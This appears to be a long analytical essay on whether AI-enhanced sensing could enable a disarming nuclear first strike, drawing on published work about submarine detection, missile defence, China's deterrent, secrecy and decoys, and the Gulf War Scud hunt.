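Seawater blocks radar, and most ways of detecting a submarine work only at short range. A submarine moving at 5 knots 100 metres down makes no detectable waves on the surface, according to Fetter and Sankaran. A radar satellite might see the wake of a fast submarine near the surface, but only in a close-up mode that requires knowing where to look. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a well-shielded submarine at a few hundred metres, and a quantum sensor at the theoretical limit of sensitivity might reach 10 kilometres. American missile submarines can patrol almost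 300 million square kilometres. Searching that area once a day with sensors that have a range of 5 kilometres would take 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones.

Pimpale is more hopeful about satellites and proposes adding lasers that could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, but accepts that only underwater drones could track a submarine once a satellite had found it. Fetter and Sankaran reply that such a drone would need its own nuclear reactor to match a submarine's speed and endurance.

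Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that the only combination that improves detection is AI with passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise. Sanchez considers even this gain evolutionary. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas. A program that responds to fainter sounds also raises more false alarms. Nuclear submarines now have so much trouble hearing one another that they occasionally collide.

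Geography also favours the state that is hiding its submarines. American submarines can hide across the oceans. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay close to home in "bastions", waters that ships, aircraft and mines can protect. Stefanick observes that new sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near an enemy's, so they are likely to help the defender first. The number of US attack submarines, which hunt missile submarines, also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

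Some specialists disagree. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, believes that AI is making the ocean transparent. Lieber and Press report that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, but those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters that the US Navy watched. China would like to track American submarines too. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) judged that it cannot yet do so, but warned that public information is limited.

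Twenty-year forecasts also assume that research continues at about its usual speed. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so that the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress at the usual rate. The last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines would then face, on its first deployment, sensors that its designers did not expect until long after its retirement. Faster research might make 100,000 underwater drones affordable, though it could not enlarge the waves that a deep submarine makes.

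### Blocking the order and intercepting what survives

An attacker that failed to destroy some weapons could still prevent anyone from ordering their use. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have endangered command systems even more than the arsenals they control. AI might help find mobile command posts and, more importantly, break into networks. But it cannot do much about a bunker 700 metres underground, whose location may already be known. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack would be most useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons struck their targets.

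Some states have also arranged to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national command appeared to have been destroyed.

Missile defence is the attacker's last resort. According to Pimpale, the current American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If the six hidden launchers in the island crisis each fired a single warhead, the leading state could send seven interceptors at each warhead and would, in theory, stop all six about 98% of the time. But decoys could draw the interceptors away, and a trick that fooled one would probably fool the others. A single submarine, which can carry as many as 200 warheads, would overwhelm the system. Pimpale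 therefore imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Fetter and Sankaran know of no workable design for destroying missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China while they are still climbing. Nuclear gliders, which both countries are developing, would fly below the reach of the interceptors that now defend the United States.

### Why 99% is not enough

An attacker must find, identify, track, hit and destroy each launcher. If it is 99% likely to succeed at each of these five steps, it will destroy a given launcher about 95% of the time. If attempts on different launchers are independent, the chance of destroying all of them falls quickly as their number grows.

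| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | All 60 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 90% |

Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker uses the same software, satellites and warhead design against every target. Suppose each of 20 launchers has a 95% chance of being destroyed. If errors are independent, one launcher survives on average, and more than five survive in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks. Suppose instead that the only possible error is a flaw in the recognition software that would hide every launcher, and that there is a 5% chance the flaw exists. One launcher still survives on average, but the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying all 20 and a 5% chance of destroying none. Shared errors make complete success more likely than the table suggests, and total failure far more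 likely.

Firing again does not correct an error of this kind, since a second warhead sent to the wrong place also misses. Shared errors also make it hard to know whether the true figure is 95%. A leading state that had tracked its rival's trucks on 100 ordinary days might think it had passed 100 tests, but if the crews would use different routes and stop using their radios in a war, none of those days tested whether it could find the trucks under wartime conditions.

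The attacker can test its missiles and practise tracking its own trucks, but it cannot rehearse the whole operation. Fetter and Sankaran note that a rival may never show its full set of countermeasures in peacetime. They give the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers had to change Patriot's software 11 times before it could work against the missiles. They had time because Iraq kept firing for weeks, whereas a disarming strike has to work on the first attempt. A cyberattack is no easier to test. Winter-Levy points out that trying one on the real network could look like the start of a war, and that a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

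### Whether AI could make it affordable

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has so far cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the rival can always afford to add missiles faster than the leading state can add interceptors. But if AI took over most of the leading state's engineering and cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, while the rival's costs stayed the same, interceptors would become the better investment. The same savings would apply to radar satellites and underwater drones. Pimpale expects AI to be capable of this by the mid-2030s and, in the longer assessment, estimates that a state with a large enough lead could then have what it needed in two to five years.

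The size of the savings is doubtful. The interceptor in the example becomes 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two thirds of their money on research and administration. Even if AI did all of that work for free, a rocket would still cost between a third and a half as much as before, so a tenfold saving also requires much cheaper production. Pimpale has some grounds for expecting this, since certain satellite parts sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

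Lalwani and Winter-Levy had raised a different objection three months earlier. They think the exposed state can respond cheaply and without advanced AI, for example by hanging netting over roads. It only has to make the attacker unsure that its system works, not defeat the system. Pimpale answers that the state ahead in AI would get around each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next, but concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than building a defence against retaliation.

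Much depends on whether the lagging state notices in time. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous windows could open if AI advanced faster than other states adapted. Thousands of satellites and interceptors would be hard to hide, unlike better software for analysing intelligence, though Pimpale suggests a state might disguise orbiting weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space. Secret progress in software would therefore help mainly with finding launchers, while the hardware for tracking submarines and stopping surviving missiles would give the lagging state years of warning. Even if the hardware became cheaper, the attacker would still have reason to doubt that the strike would work, because it would be using all of the hardware together for the first time.

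### Whether 90% is worth anything

A strike that destroyed 54 of the 60 launchers would be a remarkable military success, but the remaining six might still destroy six of the leading state's cities. Specialists disagree about how much such a result would help the leading state. Most academics accept the theory of assured destruction, according to which the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters once even a few weapons can do unacceptable damage. On this view, building the means to destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal is pointless and dangerous. Supporters of damage limitation, long the policy of the US government, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They add that a rival that believes the United States could limit its losses will take American threats more seriously.

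Schelling's rule for striking first shows why this dispute matters. Suppose that each missile that gets through destroys one city and that harm is measured by the number of cities lost. The leading state loses 60 cities if it waits and the lagging state attacks, and six if it strikes first. Striking first then does less harm whenever its leaders put the chance of an attack above 6/60, or 10%. If they consider losing six cities 80% as bad as losing 60, the threshold rises to 80%. A 90% success rate is therefore of little use to a government that expects peace, but it could tempt one that has come to think war is likely. The lagging state cannot know which of these two ways the leading state's president measures harm.

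### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union or stop its bomb programme by force. Winter-Levy writes that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack, and did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. The United States held back again later, when some officials thought a disarming strike might be possible, including in 1961, when they drafted a plan for one. Pimpale mentions a secret 1983 government study which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

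These cases are good evidence that leaders do not attack merely because they can, but the American nuclear monopoly is a weak test of what they would do in a crisis. Before 1949 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to destroy, so an attack would have been preventive, and no American president had to fear that a city might be destroyed if he waited a day. The leading state in the island crisis would have the opportunity to attack and would also fear the consequences of waiting.

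The moral barrier may also be lower than it was during the Cold War, when planners expected even a perfect strike on the rival's weapons to kill tens of millions of people through fallout. Pimpale estimates that very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, which is within the range of wars that governments have been willing to start. A president would still have to rely on a system that nobody had ever used, both in deciding to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons and in estimating how many people would die.

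## Secrecy about forces as the deterrent of weaker nuclear powers

A president who doubts that a disarming strike would work may decide not to order one, and weaker nuclear powers have long relied on that doubt. They cannot guarantee that any of their missiles would survive an attack, so they hide them and leave the attacker to wonder whether it has found them all. Strategists call this doubt first-strike uncertainty. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) traces the term to Devin Hagerty's study of the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan. *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (Avery Goldstein, 2000) applies the idea to China, Britain and France, and argues that a small arsenal can deter a much stronger enemy as long as that enemy's leaders doubt that even their best surprise attack would prevent terrible retaliation.

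Secrecy about how many weapons a state has can protect it even after secrecy about their locations has largely failed. Suppose the leading state in the island crisis has located 60 launchers and is certain it can destroy them all. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the lagging state has a few more, it still faces a 20% chance of retaliation, and more accurate missiles will not reduce that risk.

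### How much doubt is enough

An attacker that only weighs gains against losses will hold back if the chance of retaliation is greater than the gain from attacking divided by the loss from retaliation. If its leaders think losing a city would be 20 times as bad as victory would be good, a 5% chance of losing one is enough to deter them. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, though it would take 95% to reassure the Europeans. Leaders who expect to be attacked anyway will hold back only if the chance of retaliation is higher, because waiting also looks dangerous to them.

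Wu thinks Lieber and Press, who argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China, treated American intelligence as if it were perfect, while Goldstein was too ready to assume that any uncertainty would deter an attacker. Wu instead asks how uncertain an attacker has to be to be deterred.

The alternative is assured retaliation, a second-strike capability that would survive even a surprise attack in peacetime. Wu lists four ways to achieve it: build a very large arsenal, keep a quiet submarine at sea at all times, launch silo missiles on warning, or keep mobile missiles constantly on the move. In 2013 China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads, mostly stored away from their missiles, and it kept its mobile launchers in underground shelters, planning to disperse them if an attack seemed to be coming. Crews practised stopping and camouflaging their trucks when a foreign satellite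 was due overhead.

Wu infers that China's leaders considered uncertain retaliation good enough and cared more about political control of the weapons than about the weapons' survival. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China’s Search for Assured Retaliation*, think that the leaders wanted assured retaliation all along, but that political and organisational obstacles held them back. Both accounts fit the small, vulnerable force that China had.

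### The crisis of 1969

The Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 is the best test of whether a little doubt is enough to deter an attack. China had exploded its first nuclear device five years earlier. By then it had two H-6 bombers that could in theory reach Moscow on a one-way flight, and a few DF-2 missiles that could hit cities in the Soviet Far East. Soviet leaders still seriously considered a nuclear attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister wanted to get rid of the Chinese threat once and for all, which would have made the attack preventive. In August a Soviet official in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Most of China's leaders left Beijing, and in October Marshal Lin Biao put the armed forces on alert. The alert included the nuclear missiles, the only time Wu knows of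 that they were put on alert.

The Soviet Union did not attack, but Wu does not credit China's nuclear weapons for this. A former Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Moscow had not feared them. A Soviet marshal told Shevchenko that a large nuclear strike would mean world war and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. The Chinese did not seem to rely on their bombs either. When Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart in September, he promised to resist "to the end" and did not mention nuclear retaliation.

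Much of this evidence comes from a few people's recollections, so it cannot settle why the Soviet Union held back. It does show that slight doubt did not stop a stronger state from threatening and seriously considering a disarming strike. A smaller country, without China's capacity for a long guerrilla war, might have been attacked.

Foreign governments changed their minds in the mid-1970s, after China had deployed about 25 DF-3 missiles. Each missile needed many service trucks and about four hours of preparation before launch, but crews could move and hide it. In 1974 American intelligence judged that China could retaliate against the Soviet Union. To be 90% sure of destroying all 25 missiles, an attacker would need a 99.6% chance of destroying each one, assuming that its errors were independent.

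The Americans overestimated China's missile force. It did not launch a missile without outside technicians until 1977, and for half of every year, after the experienced soldiers had gone home, it could not operate its missiles. China's leaders became confident in it only in the mid-1980s. Foreign analysts could see that China had missiles but not whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could. Wu thinks this ten-year gap in perception was good for peace, because each side was cautious about an opponent it overestimated.

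One-sided transparency could remove this protection. A rival that could read the Chinese missile force's training records in 1975 would have known in which months the missiles were useless. Wu's history also leaves open whether doubt can disappear once it exists, which is the most important question for a state whose rival is using AI to search for its launchers. Wu assumes that better satellites did not restore American or Soviet confidence after the mid-1970s, and in a footnote dismisses the possibility that they did as unimportant to the argument.

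### Modelling a first strike on China

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how well China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Such a model starts with a state's weapons, estimates the chance that an attacker would find and destroy each one, and calculates how many warheads would be left to retaliate. Wu assumed that in a crisis China would move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites, which would give the attacker several opportunities to detect them. If the attacker had three opportunities, with a 30% chance of detecting a launcher each time, only about a third of the launchers would escape detection.

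In the model, China's retaliation was far from assured in all three years, 1984, 2000 and 2010. The force was highly vulnerable in 2000, before China had mobile missiles that could reach the American mainland. China had such missiles by 2010 but still could not be sure of landing a single warhead. The 1984 result is perhaps the most surprising, because China's missile force went on combat duty that year and, by Wu's earlier account, its leaders came to trust it. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

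It is harder to say whether so low a standard was wise. The United States did not attack China in 2000, but it had no pressing reason to, so its restraint is weak evidence that doubt deterred it. The inputs are also uncertain. *The Case For Campaign Analysis* (2021), which replicates and extends Wu's model, recommends entering a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the chance of finding a launcher, and calculating how much the result varies. This suits the subject because an attacker who fears retaliation will care about the worst plausible result as well as the average.

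*Is the Hunt Back On?*, which the Washington research institute CSIS published after Israel's 2025 attacks on Iranian missile launchers, applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a larger force it might have in 2035. If the United States struck first in 2025, probably no Chinese silo would survive. Even if China filled all its new silos with armed missiles over the following decade, probably only two or three missiles would survive. Few mobile launchers caught in their garrisons would survive. If the launchers were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

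Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each could devastate American cities. Supporters of missile defence think future systems should be able to stop an attack of this size, but the present system could not. On Pimpale's figures for its interceptors, about ten of the 30 warheads would get through, even if the attacker used no decoys.

By Goldstein's standard, 22 surviving launchers should be more than enough to deter. But that number depends on China having raised its alert level before the attack. China's deterrent could therefore fail if the United States hid its preparations, even if American sensors got no better at finding dispersed launchers.

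CSIS warns that it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this advantage. The United States would need to keep perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve to deter Russia. Under the old New START limit of 1,550, that would leave 775. Two warheads for each of China's roughly 350 new silos would use 700 of them, and the remaining 75 would have to cover every mobile launcher, submarine base and command post. Conventional missiles could hit some of these targets, but the United States might already have used many of those missiles in the war, and they could not reach the silo fields deep inside China. Aircraft and drones could not circle in search of mobile launchers unless the United States controlled the airspace.

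### Why China hid its silos, and how outsiders found the new ones

The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their silos under arms control treaties and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. China has resisted such disclosure. Wu writes that Chinese strategists think revealing where silos are would weaken deterrence and make war more likely. The risk of disclosure depends heavily on the size of the arsenal. A state with 1,000 silos and submarines at sea loses little by publishing a map of its silos, because an enemy would struggle to destroy them all. China had only about 20 silo-based missiles in 2010, so a map might have given an attacker all the information it needed to destroy them.

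In 2013 Wu wrote that China's silos were invisible on Google Earth, though American spy satellites might have found them. In 2021 researchers outside government found three large fields of new silos in commercial satellite images. Hundreds of silos are hard to disguise during construction, and China had to assume that the US government could find them if private researchers could. The images did not show which silos would hold missiles, so a cautious attacker would have to target them all. For this part of its force, China had moved from hiding its weapons to giving an attacker too many targets.

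### Explanations for the build-up

The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 500 operational warheads in May 2023 and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. China has not officially explained the buildup, as David Logan and Phillip Saunders note in the CSIS interview *China’s Expanding Nuclear Capabilities*. In *Discerning the Drivers of China’s Nuclear Force Development* (2023), they compare six models of China's possible goals. Most of the debate concerns the survival of China's forces, its status as a great power, and its ability to coerce others.

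Chinese strategists had described the survival motive for years. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) finds that most of them saw no need to match the American arsenal as long as each country remained vulnerable to the other. If the stronger side undermined the weaker side's ability to retaliate, however, the weaker side would have to improve its forces. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American advances might press China to expand its arsenal or adopt a riskier posture such as launch on warning. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, used Chinese-language sources to argue that a security dilemma was emerging, in which each country's efforts to protect itself made the other feel less safe.

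Silos protect missiles poorly, as the CSIS results show, and this has led some experts to look for political motives. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) attributes the expansion to Xi Jinping's ambitions for great-power status and to military aims beyond minimal retaliation. Status would help explain why China also invests in noisy submarines and ageing bombers that add little to its ability to retaliate. But silos can help the rest of the force survive even if they are destroyed, because an American attack that used 700 warheads on silos would leave few for the trucks.

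The coercion argument is usually about Taiwan. If China could certainly retaliate, an American threat to use nuclear weapons to defend the island would be less believable, and China might feel freer to start a conventional war. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, thinks China's earlier posture looked purely defensive but its new forces give Washington reason for alarm. China's missile silos don't show whether its aim is defense or coercion, because the same missile can protect China from a first strike and discourage American intervention. The DF-26, an accurate regional missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, is better evidence that China is interested in limited nuclear threats, though having the missile does not prove that China plans to use it that way.

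Survival is probably the most important motive, since Chinese strategists wrote about the problem well before the new silos appeared, but the other motives may well have made the programme larger. To the extent that survival explains it, China responded to exposure by building weapons rather than preparing to fire the ones it had. Wu (2021), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, also considers it extremely unlikely that a conventional war between the two countries would turn nuclear by accident, including through use-it-or-lose-it pressure. That judgement depends on both sides showing restraint in planning and operations, which might be harder for a leading state that had just located nearly every launcher.

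### Israel, Pakistan and North Korea

Opacity can mean hiding where weapons are or refusing to admit that they exist. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but nearly every government assumes that it does. If other governments believed that Israel had none, its weapons would deter nobody. Official silence mainly helps Israel diplomatically, because it lets friendly governments avoid taking a position on the weapons and puts less pressure on Israel's neighbours to build their own. Silence does not protect the weapons from attack, so Israel also has to keep them hard to find or destroy.

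Pakistan has practised both forms of secrecy. During the 1990 crisis, it had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, and India had to reckon with an arsenal that Pakistan did not openly acknowledge. Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and now displays its missiles, but it still keeps the locations of its warheads secret. North Korea does more to advertise that its weapons exist, through nuclear tests, televised launches and parades, because a poor and isolated country has to persuade its enemies that the weapons work. But it hides the launchers in tunnels and moves them by road. Wu similarly advises a new nuclear power to demonstrate a bomb and a missile, then make its missiles mobile and hide them.

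Better sensors threaten secrecy about where nuclear weapons are much more than they threaten Israel's official silence about having them, which continues even though hardly anyone doubts that it does. Better sensors should also be more dangerous to small countries than to large ones. North Korea has about one eightieth of China's land area, so the same number of satellites and drones could watch it far more closely.

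### The costs of secrecy

Overestimation helped to protect China in the 1970s, but it can also cause an arms race. A rival that does not know how many weapons a state has may build enough to deal with the highest plausible number. Some analysts took China's underground tunnels as a sign that it had thousands of warheads. Wu replied that China was thought to have about 1.8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each, and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for 640 at 25 kilograms each. Wu assumed that China kept about half of this material in reserve, which left 200 to 300 warheads. The argument has continued. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American research institute, argues that the two most widely cited estimates of China's arsenal, including the US government's, are much too low.

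A state's intentions are harder to estimate than the number of its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* observes that the visible changes in China's forces do not show what arsenal it ultimately wants or why, which makes it harder for the United States and its allies to deter China without provoking it. China also uses similar missiles for nuclear and conventional warheads, which may make an enemy hesitate to attack either. But the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, warns that an enemy aiming at conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones by mistake, and that China could take this for the start of a disarming strike.

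Secrecy also makes arms control difficult, since a limit on weapons means little if nobody can count them. A weaker state may reasonably want some assurance before it lets its rival count its weapons. The United States and China are in effect each asking the other to take the first risk. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe how the United States' reluctance to say whether it accepts being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation has fed distrust among Chinese experts. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials want the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before they deal with nuclear issues.

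For a state facing a rival with better AI, the most serious weakness of secrecy is that it can fail without warning. Engineers can test a concrete silo or measure a submarine's noise, but the value of a hiding place depends on what the enemy knows, which the enemy has good reason to conceal. A lagging state might trust its hidden launchers for years after its rival had found them. It would see no need to build more missiles or change the launchers' routes, while the leading state grew more confident that a first strike would work. If the lagging state discovered the truth only during a crisis, it would not have time to build silos.

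## Decoys, camouflage and deception against AI-assisted sensing

A lagging state that no longer trusts its hiding places can try to deceive the rival searching them. It can hide a real launcher, display a false one, corrupt the data that the rival's software relies on, or mislead the rival about its own plans. Armies used versions of all four long before computers, but each affects an automated detection system differently.

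### Four kinds of deception

An AI-assisted system that searches for launchers usually contains a classifier, a program that scores each object in an image or recording and labels it a launcher if the score is high enough. The classifier's catch rate is the share of real launchers it labels as launchers, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other objects it labels as launchers.

Hiding launchers lowers the share that are detected. A tunnel prevents the sensor from recording the launcher. Camouflage can work even when the launcher is in plain view, by making it look unlike the images used to train the classifier.

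A decoy adds false targets to the list without changing the catch rate. It can be a sound as well as an object. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A poor decoy achieves little because the classifier rejects it, as it does milk lorries.

Corrupting the data can affect every target at once. A state can spoil the training examples before the system is in use. Winter-Levy imagines a country adding odd disturbances to its missile tests because it expects a rival to record them and train missile-defence software on the results. A state can also break into a working system. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes a US Air Force programme, Senior Suter, that transmits signals into an enemy's air-defence network to create false tracks or even take control of the network.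 Israel apparently used such technology against Syria in 2007.

A state can mislead a rival about its intentions even if the rival identifies every vehicle correctly. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition practised beach landings and kept a large naval force in the Persian Gulf. According to the US Department of Defense (1996), this was meant to make Saddam Hussein expect an attack from the sea. The ships and marines were real, so even a perfect classifier would not have exposed the deception. A lagging state could similarly send its trucks out on random days, so that their departure no longer revealed its plans.

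### What decoys save and what camouflage saves

Suppose a state has 20 launchers and 180 decoys, and its rival has 100 weapons, each certain to destroy its target. If the rival cannot tell launchers from decoys, it can hit half of the 200 objects, and on average 10 launchers survive.

If the rival now has a classifier with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the classifier flags 18 launchers and 18 decoys as launchers. The rival can hit all 36 and have 64 weapons left. Only the two launchers that the classifier missed survive. The rival uses 18 weapons on decoys, but it has enough to spare that the decoys save no launchers.

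If camouflage cuts the share of real launchers that the classifier detects to 60%, it identifies 12 of the 20 launchers, along with 18 decoys that it mistakes for launchers. The attacker then needs 30 weapons to strike them all, fewer than before, but eight launchers survive. To save eight launchers with decoys alone, the state would need 1,320 decoys.

| Case | Launchers labelled | Decoys labelled | Launchers that survive 100 weapons |
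|---|---|---|---|
| No way to tell them apart, 180 decoys | 20 | 180 | 10 |
| Classifier, 180 decoys | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Classifier, 180 decoys that fool it half the time | 18 | 90 | about 3 |
| Classifier, 180 decoys, camouflaged launchers | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Classifier, 1,320 decoys | 18 | 132 | 8 |

Decoys use up the attacker's weapons, but they save launchers only if the attacker runs short. A launcher that the classifier misses survives even if the attacker has thousands of weapons, as long as the attacker fires only at targets the classifier has labelled as launchers.

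An attacker with 70 weapons left over might fire them at random at the 170 objects its classifier had rejected. It would destroy about three of the eight camouflaged launchers. If those objects had included no decoys or other vehicles, eight weapons could have destroyed all eight launchers. Decoys therefore make camouflage more useful, although on a busy road ordinary lorries have the same effect at no cost.

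An attacker also runs short of weapons sooner against moving targets. If it takes several dozen warheads to destroy a launcher on the road, the attacker will use several dozen more on each decoy it mistakes for one.

### Geist's argument

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception at least as much as detection. Predictions of perfect detection have a poor record. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, cites a 1996 prediction by the head of the US Air Force that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Geist thinks faster computers will not remove the reasons such predictions fail.

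Some of the data used in AI-assisted sensing will be false, because sensors break, analysts make mistakes, and the enemy plants misleading evidence. Software that combines thousands of reports must therefore rely on assumptions about which ones to ignore. More data cannot settle whether those assumptions are right, because the enemy may have planted that data as well.

Another difficulty is the amount of computation required. Many arrangements of an enemy's forces could produce the same set of sensor reports. If each of 20 launchers could be in either of two sheds, there are about a million possible arrangements. With 60 launchers, there are about a billion billion. Further reports rule out some arrangements, but they also have to be reconciled with the rest of the evidence, and Geist argues that this work can grow faster than the available computing power.

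Lin points out that the book's result applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and a program can often find a nearly correct answer with far less work by making assumptions about the problem. But Geist and Blumenthal (2019) suggest in *Military Deception* that an enemy could exploit the flaws in such shortcuts. An opponent who understands the software can try to create the worst case, even if it would rarely arise by accident.

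The hider also has better data. It can photograph its own trucks from every angle, record their radios and test disguises on them, while the finder has to learn from glimpses that may be false. Geist and Blumenthal propose using this advantage to train two competing programs. One generates fake sensor signals and the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The same methods could produce signals that make no sense to people or machines. The hider could even add signs of forgery to its real radio traffic, so that a program built to reject fakes would reject genuine messages.

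Geist calls an automated system for planning such deceptions a "fog of war machine". Insight Turkey's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, lists the machine's parts, which include altered images, forged radio signals, false data fed to the enemy in real time, and physical objects designed to fool classifiers. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) reports that developers are already rapidly adapting generative AI to produce false radar, heat and sound signatures aimed at other machines rather than people.

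The argument gives a president good reason to doubt a report that AI has located every launcher, but it doesn't show that AI will find only a small share of them. A system that cannot solve the worst case might still find 54 of 60 launchers.

### Fooling several sensors at once

The usual reply to Geist is that a deception has to fool every kind of sensor, and a decoy that looks like a real launcher may not sound like one. This strengthens Bracken's case for combining many sources. Suppose four kinds of sensor each recognise a real launcher 90% of the time and mistake a decoy for one 50% of the time. If their errors are independent, a system that labels an object a launcher only when at least three sensors do will label 95% of the launchers and 31% of the decoys, which is better on both counts than any single sensor.

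A nuclear missile truck is also hard to imitate. The Soviet SS-25 missile and its launch vehicle together weighed more than 100 tons, and they travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen. Long and Green describe ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks that can pick up a vehicle's vibration, sound, heat and magnetism. It would be hard to make an inflatable truck that reproduced any of these. A convincing decoy might need to be a real truck of the same weight, with a real convoy that used its radios, and few states could afford 180 such decoys.

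Hiding from several sensors can be easier than imitating a launcher for all of them. A deep tunnel blocks cameras, radar and heat sensors together, so their errors are not independent. If a cover blocked two of the four sensors, a launcher under it would never meet the rule that three must agree. The attacker could accept agreement between the remaining two, but would then mistake more decoys for launchers. If one program combines all the reports, a wrong assumption in it can undo the advantage of having many sensors.

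### Iraq in 1991

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles from trucks at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the coalition carried out about 1,500 strikes against missile-related targets. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study excerpted in Frontline's *SS-1 Scud*, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most, and perhaps all, of the objects the aircraft hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers to radar and infrared sensors.

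Aircrews wasted bombs on the decoys, but the launchers survived mainly because the crews could not find them. Strike aircrews saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to attack in only eight cases. More than 80% of the launches took place at night, and the launchers soon reached their hiding places. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* adds that Iraq tended to operate where many other vehicles were on the road, which produced false targets even without decoys.

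Iraq launched about five missiles a day in the first ten days and about one a day after that. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the hunt might still have contributed to the low rate of fire but did not consider the figures conclusive.

Long and Green call the Scud hunt a misleading guide to nuclear war, for five reasons:

- The United States had not spent years mapping the Scud force's habits, as it did with Soviet mobile missiles.
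- Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which gave eavesdroppers little to intercept but would be a slow and risky way to control nuclear weapons.
- The attackers had conventional bombs, whereas a nuclear warhead can miss by much more and still destroy a truck.
- A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide.
- Scuds could not reach the United States, and coalition pilots took fewer risks than they would have taken to stop a nuclear attack.

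The point about preparation is important because a disarming strike would probably follow years of watching. However, the Defense Intelligence Agency found that before the war, analysts had correctly identified Iraq's general operating areas but not the particular launch sites and hiding places. The point about communications depends on the exposed state's choices, since a government that feared interception enough might accept slow orders. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the article's research but expects critics to object to how often it relies on words such as "likely" and "suggestive", partly because so much of the American record is still secret. The Scud hunt is weak evidence about a carefully prepared nuclear strike, but it shows how badly attackers can overestimate their success during the fighting.

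### Kosovo in 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999, and the dispute over what it hit continued after the campaign ended. In June the Pentagon estimated that aircraft had struck about 120 tanks, while the Yugoslav army admitted to losing 13. NATO's later study counted 93 successful strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators had found only 26 wrecks, 14 of them tanks, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2000).

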